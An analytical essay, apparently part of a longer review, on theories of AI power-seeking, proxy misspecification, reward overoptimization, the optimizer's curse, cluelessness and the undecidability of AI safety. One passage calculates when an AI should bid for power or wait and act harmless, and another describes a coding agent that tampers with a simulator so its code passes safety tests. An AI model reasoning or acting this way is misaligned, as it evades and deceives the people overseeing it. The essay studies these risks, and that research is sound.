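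Gaining power in this sense is not always the best choice. In another of their examples, a detour gives access to three final states, while a more direct route gives access to only two of them. The detour offers more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The states that give an imperfect planner the most power may also differ from those that give a perfect planner the most. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would win, but that it seems wrong to say a buyer has the power to win. They describe an environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. In the first state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the second, a single action leads to each of two outcomes, and all the other actions lead to a third. With random rewards as before, a perfect planner has more power in the second state (3/4) than in the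 first (2/3). But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the second state's two rare actions, so it can reach only one outcome there and its power is 1/2. It has more power in the first state, where it can find both outcomes.

### Rules that do not maximize

Coherence arguments do not establish that advanced agents will be maximizers, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to these agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the player dies at once, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the chance that the player survives under several decision rules.

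| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Choose with probability proportional to $e^U$ | 0.7% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Choose completely at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Each column covers two of the six possible assignments. Under every rule, the assignments that make survival more likely than death outnumber those that make it less likely by at least two to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, which is roughly what a planner with a limited number of simulations does.

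These rules share a property called retargetability. Let $\theta$ be the setting that directs a rule, such as a utility function, and compare a small set of outcomes $A$ (here, death) with a larger set $B$ (the two fruits). The rule is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if every setting that makes it favour $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that make it favour $B$, and all of these rearrangements are different. Within any family of rearranged settings, it follows that

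$$\#\{\theta \text{ favouring } B\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\theta \text{ favouring } A\}.$$

The random rule counts as "tending to seek power" here even though it isn't seeking anything. It usually survives because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

A rule that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. A strong enough habit of choosing death also prevents retargeting. The third rule in the table is the formula for an agent that is penalized for departing from its default policy, where the default treats all outcomes alike. If the default favoured death by more than about 11,000 to one, the agent would be more likely to die than to survive under all six assignments. Training an AI to accept shutdown regardless of its other goals is an attempt to create this kind of habit.

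The theorem also requires the agent's settings to affect where it ends up, not just what it does first. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player starts on a platform with five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. An agent that responds only to rewards for the moves will usually choose one of the other four and die. An agent that responds to rewards for what is on the screen 1,000 steps later will usually climb down, because an agent that stays alive can reach far more screens.

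DQN, an early game-playing program, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could get it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later program, explores much better and is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will therefore be more inclined to seek power. Such an agent must be competent enough to reach the larger set of outcomes, but it need not foresee which of them will occur.

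### What flexibility is worth

In these theorems, an observer is unsure what the agent wants. The agent may also be unsure about the world, which gives it a separate reason to keep its options open.

Suppose the world will be in one of two equally likely states. An agent gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. It can commit to an action now, or give up $c$ of reward to keep both actions available until later.

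| Agent | Value of committing now | Value of keeping both options | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the state | 1 | $1 - c$ | 0 |
| Will learn the state later | 0.5 | $1 - c$ | 0.5 |
| Will never learn the state | 0.5 | $0.5 - c$ | 0 |

An agent that foresees the state commits at once, because it has no use for the other action. An agent that will never learn the state gains nothing by waiting, because it will still have to guess. Only an agent that will learn the state later should sacrifice some payoff to keep both actions available. If what it learns is right with probability $q$, it should sacrifice up to $q - 0.5$. With ten equally likely states instead of two, an agent that will learn the true state should sacrifice up to 0.9.

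Flexibility is therefore most useful to an agent that cannot predict the future but will see what happens in time to act. Agents in chaotic systems are often in this position. For example, people cannot forecast the weather for a particular day next month, but they can observe it when the day comes.

Economists have studied this effect for decades. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects to receive. They consider this value an important reason people hold cash and other liquid assets and put off investments they cannot undo. As *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) explains, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more can make an option valuable even to a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average result. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derives a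 formula for the value of being able to delay an irreversible project whose costs and benefits keep changing.

Limited foresight can strengthen one motive for seeking power. An agent that expects to learn has a reason to want money, spare computing capacity and continued operation, because they keep its options open. An omniscient maximizer lacks this reason, just as a traveller who knew exactly how much fuel a journey required wouldn't need to carry a reserve. Gathering information, which later writers added to the list of convergent means, is useful only to an agent that doesn't already know everything.

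This motive has limits. The agent in the example never gives up more than 0.5, and it chooses between its options without effort. Gallow notes that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition. A bounded agent has to weigh these drawbacks too.

### When power cannot be compared

Tarsney allows for chance events from the start. At each point in his decision trees, an agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about, and a larger set means more power. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an expected-utility maximizer with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome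 to get it.

Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which has much the same effect as being dead, or do something else. Free information also fits, since the agent can ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

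His proof compares two powers over ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome gets a good result 100% of the time with the veto and 92% with the boost. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it 11% of the time with the veto and 25% with the boost. Which power is greater therefore depends on the agent's goals.

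The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because it is at least as good as every other position for every goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it usually carries great risks.

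One agent's power also does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Biases for and against power

Gallow also assumes that we do not know the agent's goals, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

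The bias against chance arises because the expected utility of a gamble is an average, and averages are less likely to be extreme than single values. Suppose an agent has three options. One has a certain outcome, and the other two are 50/50 gambles, each between two outcomes of its own. If the agent's utility for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the certain option is the best of the three 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each gamble.

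In Gallow's model, two opposing biases affect plans that begin by gaining power. Such plans can continue in many ways, so there are more of them and it is more likely that one will be best. But they also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. Limited foresight makes long plans more uncertain, so it can count against seeking power in his model, whereas it counts in favour in the option-value example.

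Some of Gallow's results concern one-off decisions, where an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options. These results have little bearing on power, because power is useful mainly for later choices. His results about sequences of decisions are more relevant.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents should preserve their goals. Gallow's results support including goal preservation on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that has given up a goal is not then failing to pursue something it wants.

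### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis combines claims that need separate support. Even if power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, it does not follow that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that pursues power might also stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity, and the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would go that far. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals.

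Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. With three sheep-counting rooms on the left of the fork and two ordinary rooms on the right, going left would be best for three-fifths of the assignments. If the theorem predicts behaviour, adding Dreamland is an implausibly easy way to make AI safe. But a sophisticated agent might see all the sheep-counting rooms as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

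The objection shows that counting is not a sound way to forecast behaviour, since training does not select goals at random. But there is a simpler reason to expect an AI to avoid shutdown. Developers build AI agents to get things done, and an agent that is off can't do most of them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. To have this reason to avoid shutdown, an agent only needs to foresee that it will do nothing after it is switched off. How strongly the reason affects its behaviour depends on what else it cares about, which is Thorstad's point about the bank.

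### Wanting power and bidding for it

An agent that would benefit from more power still has to decide whether a particular attempt is worthwhile. Gallow, for example, says that becoming a billionaire would help him pursue his goals but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Tarsney leaves open how likely a superintelligent agent would be to seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would have serious consequences for it, because the answer depends on its goals and on what it could lose.

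Suppose an agent now gets 0.4 of what it wants, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful bid for power would raise this to 1, and a failed bid would reduce it to 0 because people would shut the agent down. An agent that foresaw success would make the bid. If the agent knows only that the probability of success is $p$, the bid has an expected value of $p$, so the agent should go ahead only if $p$ is above 0.4. If people offered it a bargain worth 0.6, $p$ would have to be above 0.6.

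Unpredictable events and human opposition both reduce $p$, especially for long and elaborate plans. An agent may therefore do better to be cautious, bargain, or pursue smaller gains step by step, such as by earning money. An agent with very little to lose is an exception. If it now gets only 1% of what it wants, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify a bid for power.

Caution may also be temporary. Suppose the agent that now gets 0.4 thinks a bid for power is equally likely to succeed or fail, and will learn which by waiting. Bidding now is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, because the agent can keep its 0.4 if it learns that the bid would fail. It should wait, and until it learns more it may behave just like an agent with no interest in power. If its developers might replace it in the meantime, leaving it with nothing, it should wait only if the chance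 of replacement is below about 29%.

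## Misspecified goals and unforeseen side effects

An AI doesn't have to be hostile or seek power to do great harm. It could simply be very good at achieving a goal that differs slightly from what its designers meant. The argument is easiest to state for an omniscient maximizer:

1. Designers can't write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy, a measure of success that matches their wishes in the situations they thought of.
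2. In some situations they did not think of, the proxy gives a high score to an outcome they would hate.
3. The agent knows the consequences of every action, so it compares all the outcomes it could bring about, including these.
4. It brings about the one with the highest score, which is probably one of the bad ones.

The last step is the weak one, because the highest-scoring outcome might also be a good one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which it almost never is. Their agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They ask how much information about the designers' wishes the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable. The answer is at least

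$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right] \text{ bits.}$$

Here $V$ is the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the average value an agent would produce by maximizing an arbitrary goal. The probability $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome named in advance. The factor $1/p$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach a particular good outcome, so the proxy has to be right about many alternatives.

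If $V$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That would take a lot of human judgments, but it is far less data than the text that language models train on. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't use what it learns about one terrible blackout to judge a similar one. They relax this assumption only for outcomes that fall into separate groups, with equal values inside each group. People and trained networks generalize much more flexibly, so the theorem shows how the argument could be right but doesn't establish that it applies to real systems.

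*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, defines how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, using a scale that runs from the value of what would have happened without the agent down to the value of a world arranged with no regard to human preferences. The outcome is just below the top if a robot knocks over a vase and near the bottom if an agent undoes most of what people have built, although a malicious agent could do even worse.

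### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Arbital, 2016) asks designers to consider what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would do something terrible, the article says they should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power.

His reason is that a design that fails the test is safe only if the AI is ignorant or weak, and nobody can be confident about the limits of a mind more capable than their own. He compares such a design to a rocket whose code would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the code even if the planets would not line up for a century, because the failure would reveal a more general mistake. In his view, an AI that searches for ways around its safeguards is already faulty, even if it finds none.

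A design can pass the test even if it would not use unlimited power well. For example, it could pause whenever it gained an ability its programmers had not approved, or take only kinds of action they had approved in advance. Yudkowsky also accepts precautions that depend on the AI's limits, such as shielding its hardware from radio signals, but only as a backup.

The main objection is that a design can fail the test even if it is safe at every level of capability it could reach. Every bridge would collapse under an infinite load, and engineers don't consider that a flaw. A commenter on the Arbital page raised a narrower version of this objection, about systems in which one part checks another. He doubted that one part would become vastly more capable than the other without anyone noticing, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe. The reply was that, if so,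 the system should detect a larger gap and shut itself down.

Yudkowsky's best answer to the bridge comparison is that a bridge doesn't look for ways to exceed its rated load. The test is therefore good for finding hidden assumptions but too strict as a condition for using a system whose capabilities developers can measure and limit. In *Robustness to scale*, Garrabrant worries about any proposal that works only while the AI is weak, partly because he expects capabilities to rise quickly. He concedes that people may still have to depend on such systems and "be careful not to push them too far".

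### How weaker foresight limits the damage

Optimizing a proxy mildly often helps. Suppose designers reward a report-writing agent for every page, and $x$ pages are worth $x - x^2/10$ to the reader. An agent that can write only four pages produces a value of 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5, while one that can write 20 pages produces a value of −20.

Prediction errors reduce how much an agent can raise its proxy score by choosing among plans. Suppose an agent picks the plan with the highest predicted score from 1,000 plans whose proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If its predictions are perfect, the chosen plan scores 3.24 above the mean on average. If its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the chosen plan scores only 2.29 above the mean on average. An agent with perfect predictions would do equally well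 choosing among 56 plans.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can supply, some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, does better than an agent that knows nothing. They limit optimization by penalizing departures from a default policy, with the same penalty that Ortega and Braun use to model bounded agents. They prove that a suitable proxy exists, but do not establish whether a given proxy is suitable or how far to optimize it.

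Limited foresight is still a poor safeguard, because an agent can find some damaging shortcuts without looking far ahead. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, even though the agent never had to predict more than a few steps ahead.

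### Measured overoptimization

Training can also optimize a proxy too far without any foresight, by trying many responses and reinforcing those that score well. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for learned reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. True reward first rose with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell.

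Recent experiments show the same pattern when an AI grader scores answers against a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from a different collection and had a stronger grader check its answers. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger grader also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not cause its scores to fall.

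Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by removing a random part of each checklist at every training step, so the model could not rely on satisfying any one item. With about half the items removed, the science score fell 16.4 points after its peak instead of 21.5.

A better grader helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's newly credited checklist items for which three leading models unanimously rejected the credit. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Still, judges who compared whole answers without a checklist preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklists mostly rewarded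 completeness.

Optimizing a proxy doesn't always improve true quality at first. In a small legal-reasoning experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 while the proxy score rose. By the end, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless, because it still ranks them correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of behaviour.

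How far developers can safely push a learned reward depends on how much data they used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers in the training data and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimization mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes. They tested the effect of data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human judges, and the formula fitted well. If the gain is exactly proportional to this expression, 500 times as much data increases it by only 40%. More feedback therefore moves the safe limit, but slowly.

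### The optimizer's curse

A wrong goal is a problem even for an agent that predicts perfectly, but an agent that predicts imperfectly also tends to overestimate the value of the option it chooses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Even without bias, the highest-scoring option tends to be one whose noise was favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that decision-makers should expect the option they choose to be worse than its estimate, even if their estimates are right on average.

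Suppose several options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The more options there are, the more the best-looking one owes to luck:

| Number of options | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Since all the options here are equally good, the agent's only loss is that its expectations are inaccurate. It loses more when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose it can choose a well-understood plan worth 1 or any of 100 speculative plans. The speculative plans' true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among them will typically be about 2.80. An agent that trusts this estimate will choose that plan and get an average of 0.56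 instead of 1.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what the agent would have expected before making it. If the true values of such plans have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $y$ has an error of standard deviation $s$, the corrected estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y - \mu).$$

For the speculative plans the fraction is 0.2, so 2.80 becomes 0.56 and the agent correctly chooses the plan worth 1. The corrected figure is the average true value of all plans with that estimate, so it is still right after the agent picks the highest. When all the options are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the correction removes the winner's entire apparent advantage. *SAGE* (2026) applies this method to a series of changes to an AI system's prompts. The measured improvement totaled 29.4% before correction, but the noise was larger than the real variation between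 changes, so the correction was large.

Shrinkage works only if the agent is right about $\mu$, $\tau$ and $s$. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that the choice of prior (the assumptions about $\mu$ and $\tau$) may matter most when someone has selected the results for being extreme. A model with the wrong shape can fail more seriously. In a constructed example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a straight-line model has a tiny average error on past data because it is wrong about only a few treatments. But the optimizer chooses one of those, the highest level of treatment, where the actual benefit is zero.

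An AI that improves itself by trial and error faces the same danger. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Such a change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. A system that keeps every apparent improvement will slowly get worse while its records show steady progress.

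Poor foresight both lowers and raises risk. It makes an agent less able to reach the extreme outcomes that a bad proxy rewards. But if the agent doesn't correct its estimates, poor foresight also makes it overconfident about ambitious plans, even when its goal is good.

### Cluelessness

Even if the designers get the goal exactly right and the agent corrects its estimates properly, the agent still can't foresee most of what its actions will cause. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. He thought consequences can give hardly any guidance if nearly all of them are unforeseeable.

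In *Cluelessness*, Greaves illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help.

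An action's unforeseeable effects don't fade with time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will typically be about 80 above or below zero. Suppose helping an old lady is worth 1, and the unforeseeable effects add a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. The chance that helping her turns out better overall is only 50.4%.

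However, the effects do cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the agent gives the two stories equal probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and helping is still better by 1. Like the walker with the umbrella, the agent makes the right choice even though it will often turn out badly.

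Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no evidence to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone picks an unknown book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much less if the options are all the colours a book could be. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that a restricted version must be right, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning depend on it. The two dictator stories are exactly symmetrical, so the restricted version clearly applies to them.

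Other cases have no such symmetry. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The direct benefit is well established, but saving children's lives also affects the future size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and no obvious way to weigh them. The effects on population could easily be larger than the direct benefit. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because inconclusive arguments on both sides are no reason to think the two sides equally likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

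Greaves tentatively suggests that a reasonable agent might have a set of probability assignments instead of one. Suppose giving has a direct benefit of 1, and its side effects have an expected value of −3 under one reasonable assignment and +2 under another. Giving is then worth either −2 or 3. A liberal rule permits any option that no alternative beats under every assignment, so it permits both giving and not giving. A strict rule forbids any option that some alternative beats under at least one assignment, so it forbids both. A standard expected-utility maximizer can choose between them because it uses a single assignment, but its choice depends on which assignment it uses, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

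### Rules, reversibility and deference

An agent in this position can rely less on calculating the consequences of each action, for example by following rules. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, for statistical reasons, even when nobody can trace a single act's effects. If a type of action has an average benefit of 1 with random effects of standard deviation 100, one case provides almost no evidence of the benefit. Over 40,000 independent cases, the average has a standard error of only 0.5, so the benefit starts to be detectable. This works only for effects that someone eventually observes, so it can't determine how bed nets will affect the population in 500 years.

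Rules also limit what an agent can do with a bad proxy. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that score outcomes with objectives that score the actions themselves, such as by how closely they match what a person would do. An agent trained to imitate people has less reason to look for a strange plan with a high score. But imitation also loses much of the benefit people hope to get from advanced AI, because nobody can show an agent how to cure a disease that people don't know how to cure. Adding a rule to an agent that maximizes outcomes is weaker protection, because the agent still has a reason to find an action that the rule's writers forgot to forbid.

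Preferring reversible actions preserves option value and protects an agent from its own mistakes. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −200. Its expected value is −11, so the agent should reject it. If the agent can try the plan first and withdraw with a loss of only 5 when it goes badly, the expected value is 8.5. A trial also gives the agent a second measurement of a plan it chose for its high estimate, and the luck that raised the estimate won't carry over. But a trial is useful only if the harm appears while the agent can still undo it. No action is completely reversible, since even a short trial may change who is born. An agent that refused to cause any irreversible effect could do nothing, so it has to focus on effects it has some reason to expect.

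The agent could also ask people before it acts. If they know whether the plan above is good, and asking reduces the value by 1, the expected value is 8. Marklund and colleagues recommend that agents keep learning what their designers want and ask about outcomes they are unsure of, instead of maximizing a proxy fixed in advance. People can tell the agent a lot about their own wishes, but they are as clueless as the agent about the distant future. They can also approve a harmful plan if they don't understand it.

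An agent that asks only because it is uncertain will stop asking once it believes it knows the answer, even if it is wrong. An omniscient maximizer would never need to ask, so this kind of deference offers no protection in the omnipotence test. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* therefore sets the more demanding aim of building an AI that wants its off-switch to exist. Such an AI would have a reason to let people stop it even when it was confident they were making a mistake.

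## Predicting the behaviour of an AI system

An AI cannot foresee everything its actions will cause, and its developers have the same difficulty predicting what it will do. If it is more capable than they are, they can't find out by imagining themselves in its place. Several writers go further and offer mathematical proofs that nobody can know whether an advanced AI is safe.

### Vingean uncertainty

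The engineers who built Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play against Kasparov. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that anyone who could predict every move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But an observer who thought Deep Blue was the stronger player could still expect it to win. Theorists call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As an agent becomes more capable, observers grow more sure of the result even though they are less sure of its actions.

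Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Under the usual formula, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent scores on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, which is 91% for a 400-point lead and 99% for an 800-point lead. Suppose a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time. The chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is about one in a trillion, yet the spectator needs only the two ratings to make a good forecast of the result.

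That forecast also depends on knowing the player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers have no such knowledge of a trained AI, because its goals are whatever it picked up in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When it later gets red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to seek red. An observer who was sure the robot was competent but wrong about its goal would not have expected this.

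Predictability also depends on the domain. Even a perfect player has no surprising way to win at noughts and crosses, but in richer domains an agent may use facts that people don't know. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner and can't tell that it would cool a house. An AI can surprise people even if it is less capable overall, because it may search options that they rarely consider.

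### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that designs a more capable successor faces the same problem as its own developers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses Vinge's Principle, which holds that the designer must approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Engineers likewise approve a chess program by checking how it chooses moves, because they could not list the moves in advance.

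In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with using formal proof to predict an AI system's behaviour, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. To approve the successor in general, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, or $\Box P \to P$ for each statement $P$ of this kind. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove this only when it can already prove $P$. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but each later generation then needs an even weaker one. The obstacle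 is a gap in the theory of agents that require proof. Agents that accept strong evidence instead do not face it in this form, and logical inductors do learn to trust their own later probabilities.

### Rice's theorem

Most arguments that AI safety is undecidable rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem applies to whether a program prints the launch code on some input, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which depends on the program's text and can be decided by counting.

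If a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a particular launch code, it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

1. Choose any program $M$ and any input $w$.
2. Write a new program $N$ that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $w$ without printing anything, and prints the launch code if $M$ stops.
3. $N$ prints the code if $M$ stops on $w$, and otherwise never does.
4. The checker's verdict on $N$ therefore reveals whether $M$ stops.
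5. Since this works for every $M$ and $w$, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sets out the general version, which replaces the launch code with any behaviour that has the property in question. The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" but is correct whenever it gives a verdict.

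### Is AI safety undecidable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people if the computation stops, so a perfect test for harmfulness would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment. They add that the best anyone can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate.

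The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a test that works for all programs. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers need to judge only the program they have built. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is easy to judge. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem can be proved. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no general test can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet people make reliable calculators.

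Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident, since language models with external memory can already simulate any Turing machine. But the ability to run any program does not make every safety property undecidable. For example, a machine might run any program it receives but be able to display only the digits 0 to 9. Anyone who reads its design can prove that it will never display a letter, even though no general method can predict what it will display.

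Yampolskiy has a shorter argument that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This is a reasonable argument against predicting every decision by thought alone, but it doesn't exclude predicting some of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen, and anyone could predict that Deep Blue's moves would be legal without being able to foresee them all. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the result as proved but not rigorously, and query the definition of "superhuman".

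Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, which at worst means people have to run a program to learn what it does. Developers can run an AI before they release it, and someone with an exact copy and the same inputs could predict its decisions without being as smart as it is. The harder problem is that developers don't know which inputs the AI will receive. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This goes beyond his proof, because safety requires only that certain kinds of action never occur.

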